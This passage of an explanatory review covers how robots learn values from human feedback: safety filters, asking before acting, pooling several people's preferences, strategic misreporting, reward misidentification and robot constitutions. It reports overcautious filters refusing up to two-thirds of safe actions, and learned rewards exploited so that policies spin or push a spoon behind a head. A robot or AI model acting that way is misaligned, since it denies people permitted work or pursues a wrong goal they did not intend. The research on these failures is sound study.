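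To compare filters fairly, the researchers adjusted each to let through about 2% of dangerous actions. They took 598 dangerous actions that the filter hadn't trained on, ranked them by the filter's danger score, and set the threshold at the 11th-lowest score. The filter refused any action that scored at least that high. This method, called conformal calibration, guarantees a miss rate of at most 2% if new dangerous actions resemble the recorded ones.

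The same guarantee at 1 in 1,000 would require at least 999 recorded dangerous actions. Developers can easily collect that many with a simulated ball, but for injuries they would have to rely on simulations or near misses.

At the 2% level, a filter that used the world model's own summary of the images refused 30% of safe actions. Adding safety labels to the world model's training didn't help, and that filter refused 32%. A filter with a separate image encoder, trained only to predict danger, refused 16%. The researchers then ran a planner with each filter, using a slightly different version of the last one:

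| Filter | Goals reached | Runs that hit a wall | Runs that hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| World model's summary | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The first two filters prevented most crashes but roughly halved the number of goals reached. The separate encoder avoided that drop but allowed more wall crashes than the other filters. The experiment used one maze and one world model, with 150 runs per filter, so the exact figures won't carry over to other robots.

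The first two filters were too cautious because the world model had discarded most of the information about the block. Two scenes that differed only in the block's position looked nearly the same to the filters, so refusing a dangerous action in one meant also refusing a safe action in the other. The filter based on the world model's summary also let through 15.3% of the dangerous actions in which the block was the danger, compared with 1.8% of dangerous actions overall. A developer who checked only the overall rate would have missed this, much as Robometer's good average score hid its trouble with the wrong drawer.

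Stricter settings make the filters refuse more safe actions. At a miss rate of 0.2%, the three filters refused 67%, 64% and 28% of safe actions. People may switch off a filter that refuses so much. Stopping isn't always safe either. The ball could brake, but an arm that freezes with a hot cup over someone's lap is still a hazard.

### Should the robot act or ask?

A robot can avoid some of this loss by asking a person before it takes an action that may be a mistake. Suppose it is clearing a table and is 95% sure that a half-finished drink is waste. Clearing the drink correctly earns a reward of 1, and asking reduces the reward by 0.2 because it interrupts someone. If the robot asks, it clears the drink only when the person agrees.

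| Cost of a mistake | Value of acting | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55 | 0.95 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.95 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.75 |

The robot should ask before acting when the drink is a medical sample and act without asking when it is probably flat lemonade, even though it is equally sure in both cases. Asking is better whenever the chance of a mistake multiplied by its penalty is greater than the penalty for asking. If the penalty for asking is 0.2, a robot that is 95% sure should ask when the penalty for a mistake is above 4. If a mistake has a penalty of 50, the robot should be more than 99.6% sure before it acts alone. A fixed confidence threshold, such as PAINT's 50%, therefore can't be right for both drinks.

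The robot can also reduce the harm a mistake would do. If it moves the drink to a side table instead of pouring it away, the owner can take it back, and the harm might fall from 50 to 1. Estimates of reversibility help the robot choose the version of an action that someone can undo. If nobody is there to answer, leaving the drink alone is worth 0, which is better than the expected value of −1.55 for pouring it away.

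The calculation depends on the robot's confidence being accurate. Suppose a mistake has a value of −2, and the robot is right only 80% of the time when it reports 95%. It estimates that acting is worth 0.85 and asking 0.75, so it acts. At its true accuracy of 80%, acting is worth 0.4 and asking 0.6. The burden of asking also changes with use. Someone who has already answered 30 questions that day may say yes without looking, so asking offers little protection.

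The hardest number to choose is the penalty for a mistake. People can put a price on a drink or a laptop, but for an injury, a hard limit on certain actions is easier to defend than a penalty that enough small gains could outweigh.

### Judging motions that never happen

People can give feedback on dangerous behaviour in a simulator, where a robot arm can spill coffee without hurting anyone and a person can judge the result. Training in simulation can carry over to real hardware, as the drawer experiment showed, but simulators are least reliable for liquids, soft objects and people, which are involved in many household accidents.

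World models learn about such things from video, but only if their training video includes something similar. The jumping car and the M&M's bags show what happens when it doesn't. For safety, the worst kind of error is a false success, like those *DreamTrue* found after failed grasps.

A person can also judge a plan before the robot carries it out. In 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, released recordings of difficult traffic situations together with people's scores for several paths the car could have taken next. This way, people can reject a path that heads towards a cyclist without a car having to drive it. A home robot could similarly draw its planned path over a picture of the kitchen and ask whether it comes too close to the person at the table. These judgments need no physical attempt or reset, which removes most of the burden that Tian and colleagues describe.

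Ratings of plans work best when the planned path shows what is wrong. A line drawn over a picture can show that the arm will pass above someone's head, but not that the cup will slip or that the person will stand up halfway through. Raters can also miss a danger that would be obvious to someone in the room. Plan ratings seem well worth collecting for carrying a cup past people, but they would add little for grasping a wet glass.

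### When people stand by

The robot eventually has to practise in the real world, usually with a person ready to stop it or take over. Bıyık notes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that developers have traditionally treated these interventions as failures to minimise, but researchers increasingly use them as training data.

Some methods give the robot a negative reward whenever a person intervenes. Others treat the motion just before the intervention as a violation of a safety rule. Bıyık reports that such methods have improved safety and reduced the training data needed, but argues that they lose information about what the person wanted. If someone grabs the robot's arm because the cup is tilting over a laptop, a uniform penalty on the last five seconds also penalizes the correct lift. Bıyık's group instead models both when people intervene and when they don't,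 so uninterrupted motion also counts as evidence of what they want. That evidence can be weak, as the silent participants in the DLR experiment showed.

A takeover is more informative than a stop because the person shows how to recover from a situation that the policy got into. Ordinary demonstrations rarely include such situations, since a skilled operator avoids them. In 2025, Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, trained π*0.6, a vision-language-action model, on demonstrations, the model's own attempts and takeovers by remote operators.

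Having someone stand by to intervene works only when failures develop slowly enough for them to react. An arm moving at half a metre per second may reach the person's face in less than a second. Attention also fades after hundreds of uneventful trips, so the person is likely to react more slowly as failures become rarer. When harm could be fast or severe, an automatic filter or a physical limit on speed and force has to act before the person does.

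Takeovers also complicate the safety test described earlier. Suppose a person takes over in 30 of 3,000 attempts and the rest go well. The policy's failure rate is about 1% if all 30 would have ended in a spill, and probably below 0.1% if none would have. The recordings alone can't show how many would have, because the person stepped in before anything happened. Developers can narrow the range by replaying those moments in a simulator or world model that predicts spills accurately.

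## Whose values should a robot learn when people disagree?

The methods described so far mostly treat feedback as if it came from one person, or from several people who want the same thing. Suppose the coffee arm works in the shared kitchen of a care home. At least six kinds of people then have a stake in how it moves:

| Person | What they might want | How the arm could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Owner (the company running the home) | Many deliveries, no damage claims | Settings and written rules |
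| User (a visitor ordering coffee) | Hot coffee, quickly | Ratings, comparisons, speech |
| Care recipient | Slow movements and no surprises | Speech or a stop button, if they can use them |
| Caregiver | Residents who drink enough, and no extra work | Demonstrations and takeovers |
| Co-worker (the cook) | Room at the counter, and to feel safe there | Pushes and complaints |
| Bystander (a visiting child) | Not to be scalded | Usually no way at all |

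The people with the most at stake don't necessarily give the most feedback. A caregiver who works beside a robot arm all day may correct it 50 times for every complaint from a resident.

A robot arm in a shared kitchen can make only one movement at a time, and that movement affects everyone there, whereas a chatbot can give two people different answers at the same moment. If the cook wants the arm to move quickly past the counter and a resident sitting there wants it to move slowly, at least one of them will be disappointed.

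### People who never give feedback

*How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026) uses the term "incidentally copresent persons" for people who share a space with a robot without choosing to use it. The paper notes that research on attitudes to robots focuses on active users.

Robots can inconvenience bystanders. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025) describes a talking robot in a church. Crowds around it disrupted the flow of visitors, and a couple taking photographs ended up leaning against its microphone stand. *Animated Public Furniture as an Interaction Mediator* (2026) recounts an earlier study of street robots, in which pedestrians stepped aside, changed pace or gave way to let the robots pass.

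The robot's records of such a trip would look smooth because pedestrians stepped out of its way. Engineers could count each person who steps aside as a penalty, much as they treat a push on the arm as a correction. This signal would be noisy, since people also step aside for each other. For anything worse than a detour, bystanders need protection that doesn't depend on their feedback, such as a speed limit near people.

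### What pooled comparisons lose

Even when everyone gives feedback, combining it can hide how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of the people in the kitchen mildly prefer a fast arm, valuing it at 1 more than a slow one, while the other 40% strongly dislike it, valuing it at 4 less. A majority vote would choose the fast arm, but its average value relative to the slow arm is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1.0, so the slow arm is better on average.

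If everyone answers according to their preference, the fast arm wins 60% of comparisons. A reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula then scores it 0.41 higher than the slow arm, and training makes the arm fast for everyone. If the minority's dislike were 0.1 instead of 4, the average value of the fast arm would be +0.56, but the comparisons would be the same.

The noisily rational model would weaken this result. It predicts that people with a preference of 1 choose the fast arm only 73% of the time, while those at −4 almost never do, so the fast arm would win just 45% of comparisons. But a mild preference can be consistent, and someone who would slightly rather have their coffee sooner will probably choose the fast arm every time.

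Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied this problem in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. Here, the hidden context is who is answering. They proved that no method can always recover the ranking of options by average value from such comparisons, however many it collects.

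They also showed what the standard method computes instead. With enough comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, it ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. This makes the result depend on which options people compare. Suppose engineers add a very slow arm, which everyone likes less than the slow one, though the 40% still prefer it to the fast one:

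| | Against fast | Against slow | Against very slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Slow | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Very slow | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The slow arm now wins, although nobody's preference between fast and slow has changed. This result helps the minority here, but only because someone happened to include a third speed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of scores for each option instead of one. A wide range suggests that people disagree, and a cautious system can choose the option with the highest low-end score. They tested this on text, using a dataset in which some labels rewarded helpful answers and others rewarded harmless ones. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, and the cautious version did so 13% of the time. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness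 fell by only two percentage points. A cautious coffee arm would probably slow down, but it still couldn't distinguish a dislike of 4 from a dislike of 0.1.

Averaging can also produce behaviour that nobody wants. Suppose half the people guide the arm 30 cm to the left of a vase and half guide it 30 cm to the right. A policy trained to minimise its average squared distance from these demonstrations will go through the middle and hit the vase. Asking people to compare whole paths avoids this mistake, because they would prefer a path on either side to one through the middle, and the arm could then take either.

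### One policy per person, or per group

If the arm can recognise who is in the room, it can avoid some conflicts by moving quickly when the cook is alone and slowly when the resident is there. That requires a separate reward for each person, and many people will give too little feedback for the arm to learn theirs reliably.

Every extra policy also needs testing. The previous section put this at about 3,000 attempts per policy, so thirty personal policies would need about 90,000. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, give the example of powered exoskeletons for medical use, for which US rules require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation.

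Their method, PREC, divides users into a few groups with similar preferences and trains one policy for each group. It first learns a general description of the robot's motion from everyone's recordings, without using their labels. It then alternates between two steps:

1. Assign each user to the group whose reward model best explains their "good" and "bad" labels.
2. Refit each group's reward model to its members' labels.

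Suppose a user has given three labels. If group A's model gives each label a probability of 0.8 and group B's gives each 0.5, the probability of all three together is 0.512 under A's model and 0.125 under B's, so the user joins group A. In the second step, each model also learns a little from users in the other groups, which stops the model of a group with only two or three members from fitting those members' mistakes.

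The researchers tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots with 30 scripted users. Each user cared about three features, such as energy use and posture, in different proportions, and labelled 50 or 100 short clips. The researchers compared the policies on three measures of social welfare, which can disagree, as this invented example with three users shows:

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Mean | Worst-off user | Geometric mean |
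|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Policy B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Policy A does better on the mean, but policy B does better on the other two measures. To measure how the worst-off users fared, Kim and colleagues averaged the scores of the lowest 30%, or nine people.

With three or five groups and no added label errors, PREC scored higher on all three measures than both a single pooled policy and methods that modelled each user separately. This remained largely true when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. PREC's advantage over personal policies depends on scarce feedback, since a personal model should eventually catch up as its user labels more clips.

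The worst-off users could still do badly. On the four-legged robot, they averaged only 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scripted users also suited the method because they all judged the same three features. The researchers leave tests with real people and physical robots to future work.

A more basic limitation is that every simulated user got their own group's policy. If the cook and the resident belong to different groups and are in the kitchen together, the arm still has to choose which group's policy to follow.

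### Votes and averages

Voting is the obvious way to make a choice that everyone has to share. Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023) tried it on a simulated traffic light in *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*. The light resembles a robot in that everyone at the junction shares the same signal.

They first trained a controller to minimise the total number of stops, as a stand-in for emissions. The controller kept one road on green and the other on red forever. Each car on the red road stopped only once, so the total was low, but those drivers never got through.

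In their alternative, separate networks learn to score actions for different goals, such as fewer stops or less waiting. Every five seconds, the controller asks approaching drivers which goal it should pursue. Suppose six drivers choose fewer stops and four choose less waiting:

| | Keep the signal | Change the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Score for fewer stops | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Score for less waiting | 0.10 | 0.90 |
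| Majority vote (only fewer stops counts) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Proportional vote (60% and 40%) | 0.37 | 0.63 |

A majority vote keeps the signal as it is, but a proportional vote changes it, because the choice between the two actions makes little difference to the first goal and more to the second. Proportional voting thus lets a minority win when an action matters much more to its goal, which majority voting doesn't allow. Only drivers on the approaching lanes can vote, so a pedestrian waiting to cross would have no say.

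An alternative is to choose whatever is best for the worst-off person. The coffee arm would then move slowly, even if only one person in 100 disliked the fast arm and the other 99 preferred it, giving the fast arm an average value of +0.95. This rule in effect gives everyone a veto. A veto is reasonable when the harm would be irreversible, such as a scald, but for ordinary preferences it lets the most easily annoyed person decide.

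All these rules except majority voting need to know how strongly people feel, and people who know this have a reason to exaggerate.

### When exaggerating pays

People can gain by exaggerating even when they give only simple comparisons. In the three-speed example, the slow arm won with an average of 70%. If the 60% who want the fast arm falsely say they prefer the very slow arm to the slow one, the slow arm's average falls to 40% and the very slow arm's rises to 50%, so the fast arm wins with 60%.

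In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem with demonstrations. In an assistance game, a robot tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what it is, and learns about it from what the person does. With one person, honest teaching makes sense because the robot and the person have the same goal. With several people, the robot maximises some combination of their rewards, such as the total, while each person wants to maximise their own.

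Suppose two people show a robot arm how fast to carry coffee, and it adopts the average. The first wants 0.2 metres per second and demonstrates that speed, while the second wants 0.6. If the second person demonstrates 0.6, the arm will move at 0.4, but by demonstrating 1.0 they can get the 0.6 they want.

A similar trick works on a common family of methods that match the average features of all the demonstrations. In a small simulated grid, the researchers used a program to search for the demonstration that would most benefit one of two people. The honest demonstration was best when the two people's preferences overlapped, but a misleading one was better when they had little in common.

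Fickinger and colleagues then applied a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. A procedure is "straightforward" if everyone has a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do. The theorem implies that a deterministic procedure can be straightforward only if one person decides everything or if there are just two possible outcomes. The result rests on three assumptions:

- People could have any preferences at all.
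- The robot can't use payments to discourage lying.
- People care very little about the demonstration itself compared with what the robot does afterwards.

The theorem shows that strategic behaviour will sometimes pay, but not how often, or whether ordinary users would notice the opportunity.

Restricting the first assumption helps in simple cases. If everyone has one ideal speed and likes other speeds less the further they are from it, the arm can use the median ideal. With ideals of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, it moves at 0.5, and the third person gains nothing by asking for 1.0. In a companion paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) doubt that preferences in real tasks usually fit this pattern. Passing the vase doesn't fit it, since someone who likes the left side best may like the right second best and the middle least.

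Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to RLHF in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They proved that, in the worst case, one person who lies strategically can almost completely ruin the result of an existing method. They also proved that any method that fully removes the incentive to lie can be limited to 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of people, or a quarter for a household of four.

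Their compromise takes the median of people's learned weights on each feature and plans cautiously around it. This nearly removes the incentive to lie if the robot can adjust every feature independently, but an arm carrying coffee can't always do that, because moving faster makes a spill more likely. A median resists exaggeration because it ignores how strongly people feel. In the first example, with 60% of people at +1 and 40% at −4, the median is +1, so the arm would again move fast.

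The 2020 work's different solution drops the third assumption by making people bear the consequences of their demonstrations. In its "bandit" version, people take turns choosing among a fixed set of options. The robot carries out each choice and sees what the person chose, but not how much they liked it. Afterwards, it makes one choice of its own for everybody.

Suppose someone's best option is worth 0.6 to them and their second best is worth 0.4. They lose at least 0.2 with each false choice and can gain at most 0.6 by misleading the robot, so more than three false choices would leave them worse off. If they choose 30 times, at least 90% of their choices should be honest.

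This protection weakens if the learning period is short compared with the robot's working life. If the robot acts 1,000 times after learning, a successful deception could be worth up to 600, enough to offset 3,000 false choices. The method also requires people to operate the robot, which some care recipients can't do.

Honest choices can still hide a good compromise. Suppose two people disagree about which side of the vase the arm should pass, but both would be fairly happy with a longer route around the table:

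| | Left of the vase | Right of the vase | Longer route |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Second person | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Total | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

If both people always choose their favourite, neither demonstrates the longer route. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the robot carry out a person's choice only if that person hasn't made it before, so that each person moves on to their second choice and then their third.

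These papers are mathematical, so they don't show how often people who share a robot would try to manipulate it. The companion paper cites one case of users deliberately misleading a learning system. In 2016, pranksters took less than a day to teach Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to make racist comments.

### Weighing reasons instead of preferences

A robot could also ask people why they want something. In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025) designed such a system for a robot that tests the balance and strength of frail older adults. When a test goes wrong, the caregiver and the care recipient may disagree about whether to repeat it.

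Each possible decision and each reason starts with a base score between 0 and 1, and reasons can support or attack decisions or other reasons. To find the final strength of a decision, the system adds up the strengths of its supporters and subtracts those of its attackers to get E, then calculates:

change = E² / (1 + E²)

The decision's strength moves that fraction of the way from its base score towards 1 if E is positive, or towards 0 if E is negative.

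In one example, all the base scores are 0.5. The caregiver gives two reasons to repeat the test: the robot sometimes measures badly, and people deserve a second chance. The care recipient gives one reason against it, a lack of time. For repeating, E is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the strength of "repeat" moves 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, of the way from 0.5 to 1, reaching 0.6. The strength of "don't repeat" falls to 0.4.

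Then the care recipient loses their balance. The robot adds the risk of falling as a reason against repeating the test, with a strength of 0.6. E becomes −0.1, and the strengths change to 0.495 for repeating and 0.505 against, so the robot decides not to repeat the test. People can dispute a specific part of this calculation, such as the strength given to the risk of falling, which they can't do with a learned reward.

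Civit and colleagues then computed the decision for every combination of reasons that could apply, with all the base scores at 0.5:

| Robot's decision | Caregiver wants to repeat, care recipient doesn't | Care recipient wants to repeat, caregiver doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Don't repeat | 83.2% | 92.2% |
| Tie | 3.4% | 6.2% |

The system mostly chooses the cautious option, whoever argues for it. When the researchers removed the reasons related to falling, the decisions became much more balanced. The percentages describe possible combinations of reasons rather than real patients, because the researchers haven't yet tried the system with users.

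Using the method still requires deciding how much each person's reasons count. The researchers suggest that a caregiver's health-related reasons might deserve higher base scores, but warn that this could override the care recipient's autonomy. Counting reasons also favours people who can think of more of them. The caregiver in the example gained an advantage by offering two, and someone with dementia may struggle to offer one. When the decision concerns a person's own body, as it does here, their refusal should probably be final, whatever the total.

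### Fixed priorities

Developers could avoid some of this bargaining by deciding in advance whose wishes or which values come first. *COMMET* (2025) gives priority to the robot's user. When another person is in the way or gives the robot a command, a language model uses five earlier cases to predict what the user would want. This approach is simple, and people often expect a machine to obey the person it works for. But it treats the other person mainly as an obstacle to the user's task, which is hard to defend when that person is a care recipient and the user is a staff member.

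Putting safety first has wider appeal, but most choices involve some small risk. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes a robot that finds water on a hallway floor and a woman crouching nearby in tears. A strict safety rule would have it mop the floor, while many people would want it to speak to her first. Using safety to rule out serious harm works better than putting it first in every decision.

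The robot also has to follow whatever priority its developers choose. Han and colleagues generated 8,707 household scenes, each with several possible actions, and tested ten vision-language models used in robotics. By default, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When the researchers told the models which value to put first, they picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time if that value matched their default choice, but only 13% to 25% of the time if it conflicted, which is about as often as random guessing.

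Most of these models were small. Further training on such scenes raised one model's success in conflicting cases from 18% to 78%. Language models wrote the scenes and decided which value each action served, so the study doesn't establish what real residents would want. But it shows that developers shouldn't assume an instruction in the prompt will make a robot respect privacy.

### Tests with several people

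Larger models handle groups better, but groups are still their weak point. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different team than PREC, has a model control a simulated household robot for a week at a time. Every model did worst on the episodes about managing several people, such as helping two housemates hide a present from a third. GPT-6 Astra passed 77% of these episodes and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 71%, compared with 84% and 82% across the benchmark.

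In some of the failures, the model made an appropriate decision but didn't carry it out successfully. According to an AI judge, GPT-6 Astra attempted an appropriate response in 90% of the group episodes. But the researchers designed each episode to have one appropriate outcome, so the episodes don't include the hardest disagreements, which have no single appropriate outcome.

Few studies examine robots that learn from real groups, and Civit and colleagues note that conflicts between users have received little attention. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) placed a robot in family homes to give reminders about routines such as putting phones away at dinner. One parent liked that it reinforced a message about family cooperation. Another said it sometimes came over during arguments and told a joke to lighten the mood.

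The robot had become part of family disagreements but had no rule for deciding whose side to take. A child might have felt differently about a robot that repeated a parent's instructions. The study didn't test ways of combining the family's preferences. A direct test would let several people who share a room teach one robot, apply different rules for combining their feedback, and ask each person privately which result they would accept.

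## Do learned values hold in situations the robot has not met?

Suppose the coffee arm learns its job in one kitchen and then moves to another, where the mugs are heavier and it drops some of them. Its reward still gives a dropped mug a low score, so the arm has the right goal but has lost some of its skill.

Suppose the arm handles the new mugs perfectly but carries them over a laptop. In the first kitchen, the laptop always stood on the left side of the table. People preferred paths that avoided it, and the reward model fitted their choices by penalising the left side. In the new kitchen the laptop is on the right, so the arm gets a high score for the path people would most object to. This failure is more dangerous than dropped mugs because the arm can still complete the harmful path, and its motion looks smooth throughout.

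A developer can separate the two cases by scoring the bad attempts with the learned reward. Low scores suggest that the policy is at fault, and high scores suggest that the reward is. In a third case, the reward is correct but the policy learns the wrong goal from it, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so agents can learn to run to the right instead of to the coin. If someone moves the coin, these agents get low scores, so the developer has to watch them to see whether they are clumsy or are running competently to the wrong place.

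### How a reward can fit every comparison and still be wrong

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, describe a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. Most of the training attempts approached the mouth from the front. The reward model could therefore fit the comparisons with the signed distance to the mouth, which becomes negative behind it, when it should have used the plain distance. With simplified numbers:

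| Position of the spoon | Score from plain distance | Score from signed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front of the mouth | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind the mouth | −20 | +20 |

Both scores rank every position in front of the mouth in the same order, so comparisons between those positions can't show which score is right. The learned reward encouraged the robot to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

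Tien and colleagues tested three simulated tasks. A program stood in for the human judges and compared attempts using a known true reward. The attempts came from a skilled policy with varying shares of random actions mixed in. The researchers fitted a neural network to the comparisons, trained a new policy on its scores, and measured how often that policy succeeded:

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons (largest dataset) | Success with 780 comparisons | With 7,140 | With 52,326 | With the true reward |
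|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards predicted unseen comparisons well, but policies trained on them performed poorly. Under the learned rewards, these policies scored higher than policies trained on the true reward (45 against 3 on the reaching task), so the problem was the learned reward, not the policy training.

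On the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. In the training data, fast-moving arms had scored slightly better than slow ones. This correlation did little harm in ordinary attempts, but the spinning arm moved far faster than any arm in the data, and the small bonus for speed grew until it outweighed everything else.

More comparisons helped a lot with feeding but hardly at all with the other two tasks. The larger datasets contained more attempts of the same kinds, so they probably added few of the situations that would have exposed the mistake. A larger reward model didn't reliably help either.

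On the reaching task, the policy did worse when the reward model could observe more joint angles and speeds that had no bearing on the true reward. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the distance to the mouth, which the reward model needed. With itch scratching, the policy improved greatly only after the researchers added an input that directly indicated a successful scratch. That fits the earlier evidence for teaching a robot its features separately.

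The usual check, accuracy on held-out comparisons, didn't catch any of this. In experiments with simulated errors in the judgments, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. The held-out comparisons contain the same coincidences as the training data, so a reward model that relies on a coincidence still scores well on them.

These experiments used no human judges or physical robots, and the researchers collected all the comparisons before training. Tien and colleagues acknowledge that collecting new comparisons during training might help, as it did for Christiano and colleagues. Some rewards are also simple enough to learn correctly. Training on the two larger datasets produced a roughly correct reward for a simulated running robot whose true reward depended almost entirely on speed. A person's wishes about a cup of coffee are probably more like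 the feeding task than the running task.

### Treating a reward as evidence about one setting

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests that a robot shouldn't take its reward literally outside the setting the reward was designed for. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward for a mobile robot that will cross dirt and grass. The reward favours short routes and penalises grass. The engineer never imagined that the robot would meet lava, so the reward has no penalty for it, and a robot that follows the reward literally may drive into the lava.

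Inverse reward design treats the written reward as a choice the engineer made with a particular setting in mind. It applies the noisily rational model to that choice:

P(written reward, given the true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour it produces in the training setting)

The robot then infers which true rewards would explain the choice of written reward. On a map with only dirt and grass, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce identical behaviour. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as before.

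Suppose a shortcut crosses two cells of unknown terrain and saves 4 points compared with going round. Both cells have the same value, which is equally likely to be 0, −1 or −10.

| Value of each cell | Value of crossing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 + 0 = +4 |
| −1 | 4 − 2 = +2 |
| −10 | 4 − 20 = −16 |

A robot that assumes the missing terrain is worth 0 expects to gain 4 points and crosses. An uncertain robot averages over the three possibilities, expects (4 + 2 − 16)/3, or about −3.3 points, and goes round. If it could ask what the terrain was, it would cross in the first two cases and go round in the third, for an average of +2. By the act-or-ask reasoning described earlier, asking is worthwhile if the penalty for it is less than 2 points.

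Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were more cautious and had the robot plan for the worst case. If the probability of −10 were only 10% and the other two values had 45% each, a robot that used the average, +1.1, would cross, but one planning for the worst case would still go round.

A robot that plans for the worst case across several possible rewards needs a reference point for comparing them. Adding 100 to every score under one of those rewards doesn't change which plan has the best average, but it can change which plan is best in the worst case. Of the reference points the researchers tried, the typical behaviour from the training map worked best. With it, the robot tends to prefer routes like those the engineer had in mind.

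One study tested its method in a simulated grid world. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, which the robot had not met in training. In the harder versions, the robot had no sensor for lava and received only 50 raw measurements per cell. It still entered lava less often than a robot that followed the written reward literally. The method performed worst when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

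Another version closely resembles the problem that Tien and colleagues studied. Two sensors indicated the same terrain throughout training, so the engineer could have based the reward on either one. On the test map, some lava cells registered as a target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The literal robot could head for these cells, while the uncertain robot went to a target that both sensors detected. The same reasoning could apply to the coffee arm, which would treat "avoid the left side" and "avoid the laptop" as equally likely until it had evidence favoring one.

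The method has not been shown to work in a real kitchen. It requires the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidates it evaluates. It must also solve a planning problem to infer the reward, which is slow in complicated settings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid good surprises too, steering around an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as around lava. In a home, where something is new nearly every day, such a robot might achieve very little.

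### Can general knowledge replace feedback?

Most people would tell a robot to avoid lava without first seeing it drive in, and a language model would produce the same instruction. This kind of knowledge could resolve many of the cases that feedback leaves unclear.

One approach is to put written rules in the prompt of the model that controls the robot. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call such a list a robot constitution. They generated the rules from invented dangers. A vision-language model proposed a change to an ordinary photo, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator drew it. The vision-language model then wrote harmless and harmful instructions for the new scene, and rules that would prevent the harmful ones. An automatic process later amended the rules.

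The researchers tested the constitutions on ASIMOV, a benchmark of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. With the best constitution, the model agreed with people 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written rules or no rules. Amending another constitution raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%. These scores come from questions about text and images, although the researchers also showed a robot rejecting actions that its constitution forbids.

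Written rules can also fail when the context changes. Cutting through a table leg with a chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but is clearly wrong for a robot butler clearing the dinner table. Sermanet and colleagues don't recommend one constitution for everybody, because laws and customs differ between places. But people can read and change a written rule much more easily than the weights of a neural network.

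The second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, is harder. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, based its scenes on hospital injury reports and on the physical limits of robots. They tested the leading models of September 2025:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Identify the likeliest injury in a written scene | 92% correct, on average, for three leading models |
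| Judge how an action would change the risk | 74% correct for the top models |
| Judge how severe an injury could be after the action | 66% correct for the top models |
| Point only to objects that the robot can safely handle | 39% of answers broke a stated limit, for the best model |

The models were good at recognising danger in text but worse at predicting how an action would affect it. They were also worse at recognising risks in video than in text, by 40 points for GPT-5 and 27 points for Claude Opus 4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment at which someone could prevent an injury were off by 0.75 seconds on average. A robot arm moving at half a metre per second travels about 37 cm in that time.

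The last row of the table matters most for robots, because text from the internet contains little about what a particular gripper can hold. In one example, the robot's gripper was a simple clamp that couldn't hold an object far from its balance point, and all three leading models chose an unsafe place to grasp. This weakness seems fairly easy to reduce, since Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on only 200 examples and it broke fewer limits than any other model they tested. No robot moved in any of these tests, so they measure whether a model can recognise a hazard, not whether a robot would avoid it.

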